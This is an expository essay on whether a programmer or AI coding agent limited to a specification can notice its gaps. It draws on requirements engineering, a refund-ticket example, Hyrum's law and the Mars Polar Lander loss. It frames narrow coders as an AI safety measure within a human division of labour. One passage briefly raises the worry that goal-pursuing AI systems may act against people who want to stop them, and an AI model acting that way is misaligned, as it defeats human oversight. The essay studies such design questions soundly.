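# Whether a programmer confined to the specification can notice what the specification leaves out

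## Specifications, requirements and the narrow coder

A software specification describes how a program should behave, and a programmer turns it into code. Companies usually divide specifications into short work orders called tickets, each with an author the programmer can message. The programmer may be a person or a coding agent, an AI system built on a language model that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. Either one has to tell which tickets are fit to implement as written and which call for a question first.

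Suppose the billing department of a furniture wholesaler files a ticket for a program that e-mails a reminder each night to every customer whose invoice became thirty days overdue that day and isn't marked "paid". The wording is clear, the database has all the necessary fields, and an experienced programmer could finish in an afternoon. But the ticket omits the fact that the accounts department enters bank transfers by hand, on Fridays. If a customer pays by transfer on Monday and the invoice reaches the thirty-day mark on Wednesday, the program will send a reminder for an invoice that has already been paid. A programmer who wonders how invoices get marked "paid" will probably ask about it. One who thinks only about what the program should do with the mark will have no reason to ask, even if the ticket's author sits down the hall and would gladly answer.

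### What the specification has to do with the world

The terms for describing the wholesaler's trouble come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a program should achieve. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set them out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). In her account of the collaboration, Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had resolved some basic puzzles, including what it means to refine a requirement. Their answer centered on the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project, which Zave writes "is the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

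Zave and Jackson sort statements by grammatical mood. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students that follows their paper, explains that an indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it. An optative statement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. A requirement is optative, since it describes something that should become true in the world because the software exists. A domain assumption is indicative and states a fact about the environment that must hold if the software is to bring the requirement about. A specification is also optative, but it covers only the program's behaviour at its interface with the world. A programmer should be able to implement it directly, and it should also help satisfy the requirement.

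A requirement and a specification can look alike. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) use the example of a keyboard in their lecture slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*. The requirement is that a user who presses the K key sees a K on the screen. The specification is that the program displays a K when the key goes down. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if the user can press keys and see the screen. That assumption fails for a blind user, but it can seem too obvious to write down.

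Zave and Jackson's condition ties the parts together in one line:

S, K ⊢ R

Here S is the specification, K the domain assumptions (K for knowledge) and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢, called a turnstile, means that the statement on its right follows by proof from the statements on its left. The line therefore means that if the program behaves as the specification describes, and the world is as the domain assumptions describe, the requirement will be met. S alone is generally not enough to prove R. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which applies the scheme to AI agents, gives the example of a lift. Sending a control signal belongs to S and the lift's safe arrival at the right floor belongs to R. Getting from one to the other requires facts about motors and shafts, which belong to K.

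In the wholesaler's case, the program writes to exactly those customers whose invoice turned thirty days overdue that day and lacks the mark (S). An invoice lacks the mark exactly when the customer has not paid (K). So the program writes to exactly those customers who still owe money at thirty days (R). The proof is valid, but K is false for any customer whose transfer is waiting for Friday.

*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) quotes a further condition from the same paper, which is that the specification must be consistent both internally and with the environment. Without this condition the proof would be worthless, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including R.

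A false domain assumption once contributed to an aircraft overshooting a runway. In Godfrey and colleagues' telling of the case, which they credit to Jackson, the pilot tried to engage reverse thrust after landing and the avionics would not permit it. R was that reverse thrust should be available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software had no direct way to detect that, so the developers relied on sensors in the wheels:

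- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the sensors register wheel pulses.
- K, first part: the sensors register wheel pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- K, second part: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Together, these imply R. But the runway was wet, and although the aircraft was moving, its wheels were hydroplaning, or sliding on a film of water instead of turning. Code that followed S exactly therefore withheld reverse thrust. S did not mention water, so rereading it would not have revealed the cause.

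A program can also satisfy R and do harm if R itself leaves something out. Godfrey and colleagues describe a level crossing whose gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. That suffices if the gate takes ten seconds to come down and no train travels faster than 20 metres a second (72 km/h). They then ask two questions that R does not cover, whether cars and pedestrians already on the tracks have time to get clear and whether the descending gate will block their way out. In their comic example, a city wants a dollar from every visitor to its parks, and the specification has the fee collector tell armed guards to shoot anyone who has not paid.

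When the proof fails, the slides list three possible repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. The wholesaler could hold reminders back until Friday's entries are in. It could have the accounts department enter transfers daily, which would make the assumption almost true. Or it could accept a few mistaken reminders and add an apology to the e-mail. Choosing between these takes someone who knows what an hour of a clerk's time costs and how easily the customers take offence. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) observes that Zave and Jackson's formulation gives no way to compare one adequate specification with another.

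The proof is also not usually a proof in the mathematician's sense, because K and R describe the real world, and any description of the real world is an approximation. Godfrey and colleagues remark that at best one might know that 99.99% of drivers stop at a red light. They treat the formula as a guideline, and they think it is useful in practice because it leads requirements engineers to ask clients and users the right questions. Those engineers, unlike a programmer confined to the specification, can see all three terms of the formula.

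### The narrow coder

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) takes Zave and Jackson's scheme to mean that requirements engineering is complete once engineers have found a suitable K and S, and that what remains is largely the technical task of implementing S. A narrow coder is an implementer, human or AI, whose whole job is that task. It works from S, the existing code and the interface, and does not see or reason about K or R. At the level crossing, it would receive the figure of 200 metres, but not the gate's ten seconds or the speed of the trains, and would write correct code for 200 metres.

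"Narrow" here describes the knowledge a coder uses on a ticket, not its skill or everything it has learned. A narrow coder may be better than any human at concurrency bugs or memory layout. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has seen plenty of text about bank transfers and the delays in recording them. It still counts as a narrow coder if it uses none of that on the ticket, whether because of its training, its instructions or the design of the system around it. The same is true of a human contractor who knows how accounts departments work but has learned that nobody pays contractors to think about it.

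Every programmer has a consequence model, meaning a representation of what follows from a choice, since writing a loop involves predicting what the loop will do. The narrow coder differs from other programmers in how far its model reaches.

A coder whose predictions stop at the program's output can work out which e-mails the reminder program will send for any given state of the database. The coder can therefore catch a mistake in counting the thirty days, or see that an invoice with no due date would crash the program.

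What a specification leaves out can include the behavior of calling programs, the other software that starts this program or uses its results. Suppose the wholesaler's scheduler restarts any job that ends in an error. If the reminder program fails after 400 of 1,000 e-mails, the restarted run starts from the beginning and sends 400 customers the same reminder twice. Each run, taken separately, sends only e-mails that the ticket calls for. A coder will notice the duplicates only by considering what the scheduler does after a failure.

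A programmer's attention can extend beyond the specification to the people the software affects and the conditions under which it runs. Examples include a customer who paid on Monday, a clerk who types in transfers on Fridays, and a wet runway.

A narrow coder models a program's consequences only as far as its interface. Actual programmers mostly fall between the cases above, and see further on some tickets than on others. The strict definition is still useful because it shows what a programmer can learn from the specification and the code alone.

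A gap is a point where code can follow the specification and still fail the requirement, or where the specification gives no single answer. A reader can find some gaps from the specification alone, but others only by comparing it with facts or purposes outside it.

### Who thinks about consequences

The proposal is for narrow coders to work as part of a division of labour. Product owners, who decide what a piece of software is for, hold R. They work with domain specialists to work out K and write S. The coder implements S. Reviewers examine the result before release, and operators watch the running system and switch it off or roll it back if something goes wrong. The coder can ask these people a clarifying question about something the specification does not settle, or it can escalate, handing the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority instead of guessing.

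Much of this is ordinary practice in software companies, and recent writing on AI agents recommends something close to it. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, requirements documents for agents can record what stakeholders need, how much authority the agent has, the conditions for accepting its work and how a human can intervene. The survey also distinguishes what a machine can check from what it cannot. A system can monitor a deadline once someone has specified it, but interpreting a domain commitment requires the judgment of an authorized stakeholder. Later, monitoring detects regressions, and incidents can lead people to revise the requirements. On this picture, people who can see K and R are involved both before and after the coder does its work, so the coder can be narrow.

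The arrangement is attractive for AI safety because it might yield capable software work from systems that do not reason about outcomes in the world. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue open-ended goals and choose actions by their effects on the world, including effects on people who might want to stop them. A coder with no representation of users, operators or managers has no basis for making plans about them.

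The general form of the idea comes from K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he writes that studies of superintelligence have typically pictured an AI system as the mind of a rational agent pursuing its own utility. He suggests looking instead at how people develop AI systems and at what the systems do, which is mostly to perform tasks. He calls this alternative Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, defines a service in his sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A ticket fits this definition well, since it covers one change to the code, has a fixed computing budget and comes to an end. His account includes agents. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, he calls them "a class of service-providing products", which AI development can produce among other things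 but does not need in order to progress.

The narrow coder is a stricter notion than Drexler's service, though. Drexler bounds the task, the resources and the time. A coding service could finish the reminder ticket within an hour and a fixed budget but spend half of that hour reasoning about the wholesaler's customers, so it would be bounded without being narrow. The case for task-bounded services therefore does not depend on the narrow coder.

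The wholesaler's problem also appears in AI safety research, on a larger scale. Kaindl and Ferdigg, in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, describe as a major concern that even a benevolent superhuman AI could do serious harm if people cannot state its objective precisely. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the stated objective is a specification (S), and what people wanted from it is a requirement (R). The division of labour is meant to keep the mismatch between the two small by cutting the work into tickets and leaving a person available to answer for each.

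A coder must notice that a decision is needed before it can hand that decision back to the people who reason about consequences. If a gap is visible only when the specification is compared with K or R, noticing it seems to require the reasoning that is someone else's job under the division of labour.

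## Kinds of gap and what it takes to notice each

An online shop that sells in euros wants a function that its customer service software can call to give customers their money back. The ticket has four lines:

- Refund `amount` to the customer of `order_id`.
- Always return a receipt.
- Raise an error if the refund fails.
- Retry if the payment gateway does not answer in 10 seconds.

The payment gateway is the outside service that moves the money. A function "returns" a receipt by handing it back to the program that called it, and it "raises an error" by breaking off and giving the caller an error instead. A programmer could start typing at once. But the ticket has at least six gaps:

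1. It has no rule for an `amount` above the price the customer paid.
2. `amount` could be in euros or in cents.
3. "Always return a receipt" conflicts with raising an error.
4. A refund that timed out may have gone through anyway, and then the retry pays the customer twice.
5. Company policy requires a second approval for refunds above 500 euros.
6. Every night an accounting program parses the receipt, which means that it picks the figures out of the receipt's text.

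Gaps 1 to 3 are internal, since a careful reader can find them in the ticket's own text and logic. Gaps 4 to 6 are external, and a reader can find them only by comparing the ticket with facts about the gateway, the company or other software.

### What the ticket gives away

To notice gap 1, a coder needs to know that `amount` comes from the caller, that an order has a price, and that nothing in the ticket keeps `amount` from exceeding that price. Programmers routinely try extreme values, and here a call for 400 euros on a 40-euro order is enough to expose the gap. The ticket doesn't specify whether the function should refuse, pay 40 or pay 400. The coder can notice this without thinking about customers.

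Real refund interfaces do settle it. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, part of its instructions for programmers, a call that asks for more money than is left on a payment raises an error. The limit is the amount left because Stripe allows several partial refunds of one payment. Two 30-euro refunds on a 40-euro order would together exceed the price, even though each is below it. A coder will find that case only by considering calls in sequence, but this still involves nothing beyond the function and its records.

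Omissions of this sort survive in documents that many engineers have read. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, searched 5G mobile network specifications for correctly formed messages that can arrive at a moment the text doesn't cover. One such message tells a base station to close some of a phone's data sessions, but the specification has no rule for a listed session that is no longer active. The researchers compared two independently built implementations. OpenAirInterface skips the inactive session and closes the others on the list, while srsRAN rejects the whole command and disconnects the phone.

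Noticing gap 3 takes even less knowledge. The coder needs to know only what "return" and "raise" mean, because the ticket already includes the possibility of failure. In most programming languages, a call can return a value or raise an error, but not both, so the ticket's two requirements for a failed refund contradict each other.

Contradictions are also easier for a machine to find than omissions. *Synthesizing Skeletons for Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2018) concerns synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications written in logic. If a specification requires too much, no program can meet it, and the synthesis algorithm visibly fails. If it requires too little, the algorithm succeeds, but the user can't tell which behaviour the specification required and which the algorithm chose. Coding agents seem to show a similar pattern. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh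 and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps into missing, ambiguous and contradictory information, and results for the contradictory kind suffered least when an agent had only the task's text.

A person can still miss gap 3 by reading the specification too charitably. Someone who reads "always" as "whenever the refund succeeds" has made a choice, perhaps without noticing, and it would be the wrong one if the customer service staff also wanted a written record of failed attempts.

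### Does gap 2 take knowledge of money?

The unit of `amount` is the hardest of the six gaps to classify, and it permits large mistakes. If the caller passes 40, meaning euros, and the function hands that number to a gateway that counts in cents, the customer receives 40 cents. If the caller passes 4,000, meaning cents, and the function treats it as euros, it tries to pay out 4,000 euros. A check against the price paid, which would close gap 1, stops the overpayment but not the underpayment.

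To notice gap 2, the coder needs to know that people express money in more than one unit. This is similar to what a programmer would need for a laboratory's ticket to "dispense `amount` of the reagent into vial `vial_id`". Even without knowing chemistry, the programmer can ask whether the amount is in grams or milligrams, because quantities have units and the ticket doesn't give one. A ticket to "send `amount` tickets to the customer" has no such gap, so the coder does have to know something about what is being measured. The refund ticket also provides a clue, since it gives a unit for the waiting time (10 seconds) but none for the money. A dictionary supplies roughly the knowledge required, and the coder doesn't have to predict what a refund does to anyone. Gap 2 is therefore internal if reading the ticket includes understanding its words, which seems sensible. It would be external under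 a stricter definition that allows the coder to use only grammar and logic.

Even a thorough knowledge of money doesn't guarantee that the coder can settle the unit. Stripe's instructions require a whole number in the currency's smallest unit. *Create Refund*, from the revenue analytics company Baremetrics, has the same rule, so a refund of 100 US dollars is entered as 10,000. But Baremetrics makes an exception for the Hungarian forint, which it treats as having no decimal places, though others sometimes treat it as having two. An expert on Hungarian currency would still have to look that up. In the shop's case, the coder may find the answer in the existing code, if it stores the price of a 40-euro order as 4000, but otherwise somebody has to ask.

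### What the ticket does not give away

Unlike the unit of `amount`, the line behind gap 4 has one natural reading, and the coder can implement it correctly: wait ten seconds, then send the request again. To notice the gap, the coder must know that a missing answer is different from a refusal. The gateway may have paid the customer, and its reply may have been lost on the way back. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns programmers that after a failed connection they might not know whether Stripe received or carried out the request.

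A programmer who considers the gateway can easily work out the consequences. If a 15-euro refund on a 40-euro order succeeds but the reply never arrives, the retry sends another 15 euros. The total of 30 is below the price, so a check for gap 1 finds nothing wrong. If the refund is for the full 40 euros, a gateway that works like Stripe's would reject the retry because nothing is left to refund. The function would then raise an error as instructed, and customer service would believe that the refund had failed when the customer already had the money. The ticket covers success and failure but not an unknown result, and Stripe advises programmers to treat the results of certain server errors as unknown too.

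The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to a request so that the gateway can recognise a repeat. If the retry carries the original key, the gateway returns its first response and doesn't pay again. Stripe keeps these keys for at least 24 hours and warns that a new key can start a second operation. But to choose the key correctly, the coder has to know something from outside the ticket, that two identical requests can be for separate refunds. If the coder derives the key from the order number and a customer returns two 15-euro items from one order on the same day, the gateway will treat the second refund as a repeat of the first and won't pay it.

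All of this is familiar to programmers who have worked with networks, and they may well notice gap 4 without knowing anything about the shop. The gap is still external, because the decisive fact is what happens on the other side of the interface. A coder whose model of consequences ends at the program's own output will see a request, no reply and another request, as the ticket prescribes.

Neither testing the code nor studying the gateway's instructions would reveal gap 5. The function pays out 700 euros on one employee's instruction, the gateway accepts the request, and the receipt is correct. To notice the problem, the coder must know the company's policy on such payouts, or at least know that companies tend to have one and wonder whether this company does.

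Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, measured how much tickets leave implicit. They interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information they need before they start to write code, and drew up six categories. These include intended function, technical context, business semantics (where an approval rule like this one would belong), and interfaces and protocols (roughly where gap 4 falls). They then compared 163 real bug reports and feature requests with the changes that developers eventually made. On average, a request left implicit 4.53 points that mattered for the implementation, including 0.99 about interfaces and protocols and 0.60 about business semantics. The tasks came from projects such as OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, and code that pays out a company's money probably has more business rules behind it.

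To notice gap 6, the coder must know that the accounting program exists and how it reads a receipt. Suppose the program looks for the word "Refund" followed by a colon and a figure. A customer would understand a new receipt that says "We have refunded 40.00 euros", but the accounting program would skip it and the refund would never reach the books. A coder with access to all the company's code could search it for programs that use receipts, but would first have to think that another program might use them. A narrow coder can't do this because it requires thinking about calling programs.

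The ticket's author can turn an external gap into an internal one by writing down the missing fact, but only if the author thinks of it. If the ticket had a fifth line, "refunds above 500 euros need a second approval", a coder would see that the function receives an amount and an order number but nothing about approvals, and would have to ask where the approval comes from. Whether a gap is internal or external therefore depends on the text of the ticket.

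### Two programs that both satisfy the specification

There is a formal test for whether a specification leaves something open, and at first sight it offers a narrow coder a way to look for gaps mechanically. A specification S is loose if there are two programs P and Q such that

P satisfies S, Q satisfies S, and P(x) ≠ Q(x) for some input x.

Here P(x) stands for everything P observably does in response to x, including the messages it sends to the gateway, and x includes the state of the records when the call arrives.

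Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use nearly the same definition for programming requests in English. They call a request ambiguous only if it has two plausible interpretations that give different outputs for some input. In one example, the request is to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers and keep the rest in order. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. Another keeps the first copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A coder who has only the request can find the question to ask by writing both programs and comparing their outputs on a short list.

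The test can also expose an omission that is easy to overlook because the specification seems reasonable. Finkbeiner and Torfah consider an arbiter, a program that decides which of two clients may use a shared resource. The specification is that the two must never have access at the same time. Their method marks each output as true, false or open, where "open" means that the specification allows either value, and here it marks every output open. An arbiter that never grants access satisfies the specification. If the author adds that the first client must get access one step after requesting it, an arbiter can still deny the second client access forever.

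On the refund ticket, the test easily finds gaps 1 and 2, because programs that satisfy the ticket can differ on whether they pay the excess and whether they count in euros or cents. It misses gap 3 because no program can satisfy the ticket when a refund fails, which leaves the test nothing to compare. It also misses gap 5. A program that withholds 700 euros because the refund lacks a second approval violates the ticket's first line, so it isn't among the candidates. The programs that do satisfy the ticket all pay the money, so the test finds no disagreement, even though they all break the company's policy.

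Gaps 4 and 6 do show up as differences between programs, because one retry carries the original key and another doesn't, and because receipts can have different wording. But the programs also differ in many other ways. They may answer in a fifth of a second or in two seconds, write to the log before or after contacting the gateway, put the amount before or after the order number on the receipt, and end the receipt with or without a full stop. Every specification leaves timing, ordering and wording open somewhere, and a coder who asked about every difference would never finish the ticket. Ten independent choices with two options each already allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different programs.

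Even a programming language's own specification can leave behavior open. The C standard doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates certain parts of an expression, so in f() + g() either function may run first. *The Right Kind of Non-Determinism* (2022) points out that the effects are observable even in small, natural programs, and presents a way to verify that a C program behaves correctly under every order the standard permits. Where it works, this is better than asking, since the programmer no longer needs to care which order the compiler picks. But it requires a statement of what "correctly" means, so someone must already have decided what matters.

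The definitions that researchers use in practice therefore contain a filter. In Yang and colleagues' definition, the filter is the word "plausible". Nobody would count a receipt without a full stop as a rival interpretation of the ticket, but ruling it out takes judgment, which the formula doesn't supply. Dang and colleagues are more explicit. They require that the program can actually reach the situation in question and that the permitted behaviours differ observably. These conditions exclude a good deal, but not freedom that the specification's writers granted on purpose.

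Models often mistake this deliberate freedom for an omission. Dang and colleagues gave whole 5G specifications to two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and asked them to list what was underspecified. Of the 530 findings, 244 were genuine by the researchers' definition, while 185 made this mistake. One model reported that the rules for which traffic must give way were underspecified, and quoted the clause that leaves the decision to the network's operator. A much smaller model did better when the researchers questioned it about the text one protocol step at a time. About 94% of its 197 findings were supported either by both of the two experts or by a review of existing implementations.

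This is good evidence that a reader confined to the text can find internal gaps with few false alarms, given a sound procedure, although the researchers could not measure how many gaps the procedure missed. They regard whether a particular looseness was intended as a separate question, which the model cannot settle.

The correct output can also change while the specification stays the same. *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations* (Attie, Zaraket and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to correct a specification using examples of a program's behaviour that a developer has labelled good or bad. One of its example programs searches a list for a number and returns its position. If the list is 5, 2, 7, 6, 7, 8 and the number is 7, there are two right answers, and either will do for most purposes. The paper then supposes that someone wants to use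 the search in a priority queue, where an element's position has a meaning, and that only the rightmost match is acceptable. This new use makes the other answer wrong, even though it satisfies the original specification.

### Hyrum's law

Experience with widely used software suggests that a coder cannot dismiss any difference as harmless by nature, even the order of items in a list nobody promised to sort. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, found while working on large migrations that even very simple changes to a library could cause failures in some remote system. His conclusion, now known as Hyrum's law, is that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its makers promise.

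The standard example is the hash table, which stores items so that a program can find them quickly. The items come out in an order that results from internal arithmetic and has no meaning. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* recounts that programmers rely on such details even where the documentation prominently warns against it. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes the same problem among experts working on LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. Code inside a compiler can come to depend on hash order, or on the order in which a sorting routine leaves equal elements, and the compiler's output may then vary from one build to the next.

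Gap 6 is a small case of Hyrum's law. The shop never promised anyone a particular wording for its receipts, but somebody in accounting wrote a program that relied on the wording they had. An ordinary bug fix can run into a similar problem. One request in the collection by Zhou and colleagues is for OpenRefine to stop removing spaces at the edges of fields when it imports tab-separated files and the user has switched trimming off. A programmer could satisfy it by changing the import of tab-separated files alone, or of comma-separated files too. The request does not mention that the developers wanted the import of comma-separated files left exactly as it was.

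The law, however, applies only when there are enough users. The shop's refund function may have only three callers, in which case nearly all the differences between its 1,024 possible versions will matter to nobody. Specifying every detail in advance would also prevent useful changes. Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, counts changes to observable but unspecified behaviour among the large sources of opportunities to make software faster. A shop that froze the timing, the log and the exact text of its receipts would give up those opportunities and would be unable to correct a spelling mistake. So a coder can neither treat every unspecified detail as a gap nor dismiss a whole class of details as safe. The coder also can't tell from the ticket which details callers rely on, because its four lines would be the same whether or not the accounting program existed.

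## The argument, premise by premise

Somebody at the shop knows that an accounting program reads the receipts. Under the division of labour that should be enough, since the coder can always ask. The argument against the narrow coder is that having people to ask is no help to a coder who can't notice that there is something to ask about. In numbered form:

1. Every practical specification has gaps.
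2. Something is a gap only relative to a purpose.
3. Recognising a gap therefore takes a model of the purpose and of what the code will do in deployment.
4. A narrow coder has no such model.
5. So a narrow coder cannot reliably notice what to hand back to the people who do have one.

A company that accepts this seems to face a dilemma. It can let the coder reason about customers, clerks and operators, but this gives up the limitation that made the narrow coder attractive for AI safety. Or it can keep the coder narrow and accept that some gaps in the specification will reach the running system.

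The argument is a reconstruction, and people whose work supports one premise should not be assumed to endorse the whole. Premise 2 draws on Zave and Jackson's formula, under which a specification is adequate only with respect to some requirement. The best defence of premise 3 is in a 1985 essay on programming. Premise 4 is close to the definition of a narrow coder. The dilemma resembles a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about whether an AI system could be very good at intellectual work without the machinery for pursuing goals in the world. Their conversation, from September 2021, is on the EA Forum.

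Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. The software requests that Zhou and colleagues examined support it, and Yudkowsky gives a more general reason in the same conversation, when discussing regulations for bureaucrats. People who write regulations don't trust bureaucrats to pursue a goal honestly, so they work out themselves which actions would achieve it and write those down as rules. But the world is complicated, and a rulebook that worked as well as someone observing and thinking would be unmanageably long. Someone writing a ticket faces much the same problem. "Every" is still too strong, since a ticket to sort a list of numbers may be complete in practice. The argument requires only that gaps are common and that the coder can't tell which tickets are complete.

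### What programmers know and documents leave out

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and treats the code and its documentation as secondary. Naur called this understanding a "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which aspect of the world each part of the code matches.

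Most of the world has nothing to do with any given program, so somebody has to decide which parts do. Naur writes that this decision "can only be made by someone who understands the whole world". Since nobody does, a more modest reading is that nobody can pick out the relevant facts by looking only at facts someone has already selected. The wholesaler's habit of entering transfers on Fridays is one of thousands of facts about its accounts department, and only someone who connects it with a program that reads the "paid" mark will see that it is relevant.

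Naur's main example concerns two groups of programmers. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and a contract for personal advice from group A. It submitted its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group A saw at once that group B had ignored facilities already in the compiler, though the documentation discussed them at length, and had proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A could suggest simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

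The example supports well the idea that a text can contain the relevant information without conveying it. It supports premise 3 less well, because group B's mistakes were poor fits with an existing design, whereas premise 3 concerns a specification that fails its requirement. Naur also relies on his own experience and on what others told him. He complains that nobody has tested programming methods in satisfactory controlled experiments, but the same could be said of his alternative.

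Three years later, Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) reported on interviews with people from 17 large projects in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*. One of the three problems they analysed was what they call the thin spread of application domain knowledge, meaning that few of the staff knew much about the field in which people would use the software. According to Ralph Johnson, in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a wiki page that quotes from the study, the systems were mostly military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more. Designers needed scenarios of how people would operate the system, but customers too seldom passed these on. On about a third of the projects, one senior engineer had remarkable control over the direction and the outcome, and colleagues sometimes credited this person with saving the system. These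 engineers stood out for their knowledge of the domain. Johnson quotes one person who estimated that acquiring such knowledge had cost somebody a hundred million dollars.

These findings fit premise 3, but they also describe something like the proposed division of labour. Most of the staff knew little about the domain and depended on one or two people who knew a lot. This arrangement produced working systems at least some of the time, and its weak point was getting knowledge to the people who needed it. Martine Devos, commenting on Johnson's page, adds that customers often don't know the scenarios or don't want to share them, and that sometimes both sides begin to understand the problem only once they start building. In that case, even a question the coder thinks to ask may have no ready answer.

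### Mars Polar Lander

The strongest case for the argument is NASA's loss of Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day of its landing. In *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, published in March 2000, a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory traced a likely cause to a single sentence missing from the software specification.

The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 metres above the surface, while it was still hanging from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg was there to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the jolt of unfolding also disturbs the sensors. In tests they typically gave a false touchdown signal that lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The program could turn that signal into a crash as follows:

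1. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere.
2. If a sensor indicated touchdown twice in a row, the program set a stored value for that leg to "true". A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two such readings.
3. The signal ended and the sensor read correctly again, but the program never set the stored value back to "false".
4. At 40 metres, the program checked for sensors stuck in the touchdown position. It found none, so it treated all the sensors as healthy.
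5. It then enabled the engine cut-off, found "true" stored for a healthy leg, and stopped the engines.

The lander would have fallen from there and hit the ground at about 20 metres a second. The programmers of the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault with one line of code that resets the stored value.

One of the requirements for the whole spacecraft had the software start reading the sensors early, to keep the load on the processor constant, but barred it from using the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later 40). The engineers meant this restriction to protect against failed sensors and false signals, though they did not write the reason down. When they carried the requirements over into the software specification, they copied everything except the restriction, so the programmers had no instruction to ignore the early readings. Nobody tested whether the software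 ignored them, because the tests followed the written requirements.

Other people on the project had the information the programmers lacked. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. On 30 June the team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but nobody mentioned the signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. JPL writes in one place that the sensors' behaviour was understood, and in another that the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. Both can be true if the knowledge stayed with the mechanical engineers, and JPL suspects that they did not report the test results in time. A year later the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The flaw was discovered only when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed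 the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines stop.

The cause is not certain, since the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the board found "compelling evidence" of premature shutdown but could not rule out other failures. But the flaw itself is not in doubt. In each of two tests with the 2001 lander's legs under Mars-like conditions, at least one sensor gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines.

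The case strongly supports premise 5. A question as simple as "can these sensors indicate touchdown before we land?" would probably have been enough. The programmers had colleagues who knew the answer, and they could have asked at meetings that were well attended and had their action items tracked, but nobody there had a reason to ask.

This case supports premise 3 less clearly. The programmers understood that the engines should stop only once the lander was on the ground. They included a check for faulty sensors and tested it with a sensor stuck in the touchdown position. They were missing a domain assumption, one fact about how the legs behave when they unfold. A programmer who reasoned at length about the landing but didn't have that fact could have written the same code. Widening a coder's consequence model therefore gives no protection unless somebody also supplies the facts.

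The software specification also contains a trace of the problem. The program had to register a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor, and it had to be able to read the sensors both before and after the cut-off was enabled. The text leaves open whether two readings from before the cut-off was enabled still count. One program could keep them and another discard them, and both would fit the wording. A coder could discover that the two behave differently without knowing anything about landing legs, by comparing them on a sensor that briefly indicates touchdown and then stops. The engineer with the button ran that comparison by accident. But the input would look absurd to someone who believed that the sensors respond only to the ground, because it would mean that the lander had touched down at 1,500 metres and taken off again. The coder could have found the difference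 in the text, but would have needed the missing fact, or at least a habit of distrusting sensors, to see that it mattered.

The same software had another error, even though the requirements behind it were sound and much like those of earlier missions. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if it heard no command from Earth for a set time. After landing, though, the code would not start counting until it had received a command, so the lander would wait forever if the receiver had failed on the way down. The reviewers missed this error as well, and JPL remarks that they could have found it by asking the right questions. Since they missed an error of pure logic, they might have missed the touchdown fault too, even with a complete specification.

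### Gaps that need no purpose

Premise 2, that something is a gap only relative to a purpose, is false for internal gaps. The refund ticket contains a contradiction between returning a receipt and raising an error, and it omits the unit of money. Both gaps exist regardless of what the shop wants refunds for.

A defender of the premise could reply that even a contradiction matters only because somebody wants a program that runs. That is true, but defending premise 2 this way undermines premise 3. Even a narrow coder knows that the author of a ticket wants a working program that does something definite. If knowing this counts as having a model of the purpose, the narrow coder has one, and premise 4 is false.

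The premise holds for external gaps. Paying out a large refund without a second approval is a fault only because the company wants that approval. A programmer also needs to know the purpose of the software to tell whether a freedom the specification allows is harmless or harmful, as in the example of the search program and the priority queue. The argument therefore still holds, but only for gaps that can't be found without comparing the specification with the world.

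### Having a model, borrowing one, following a rule

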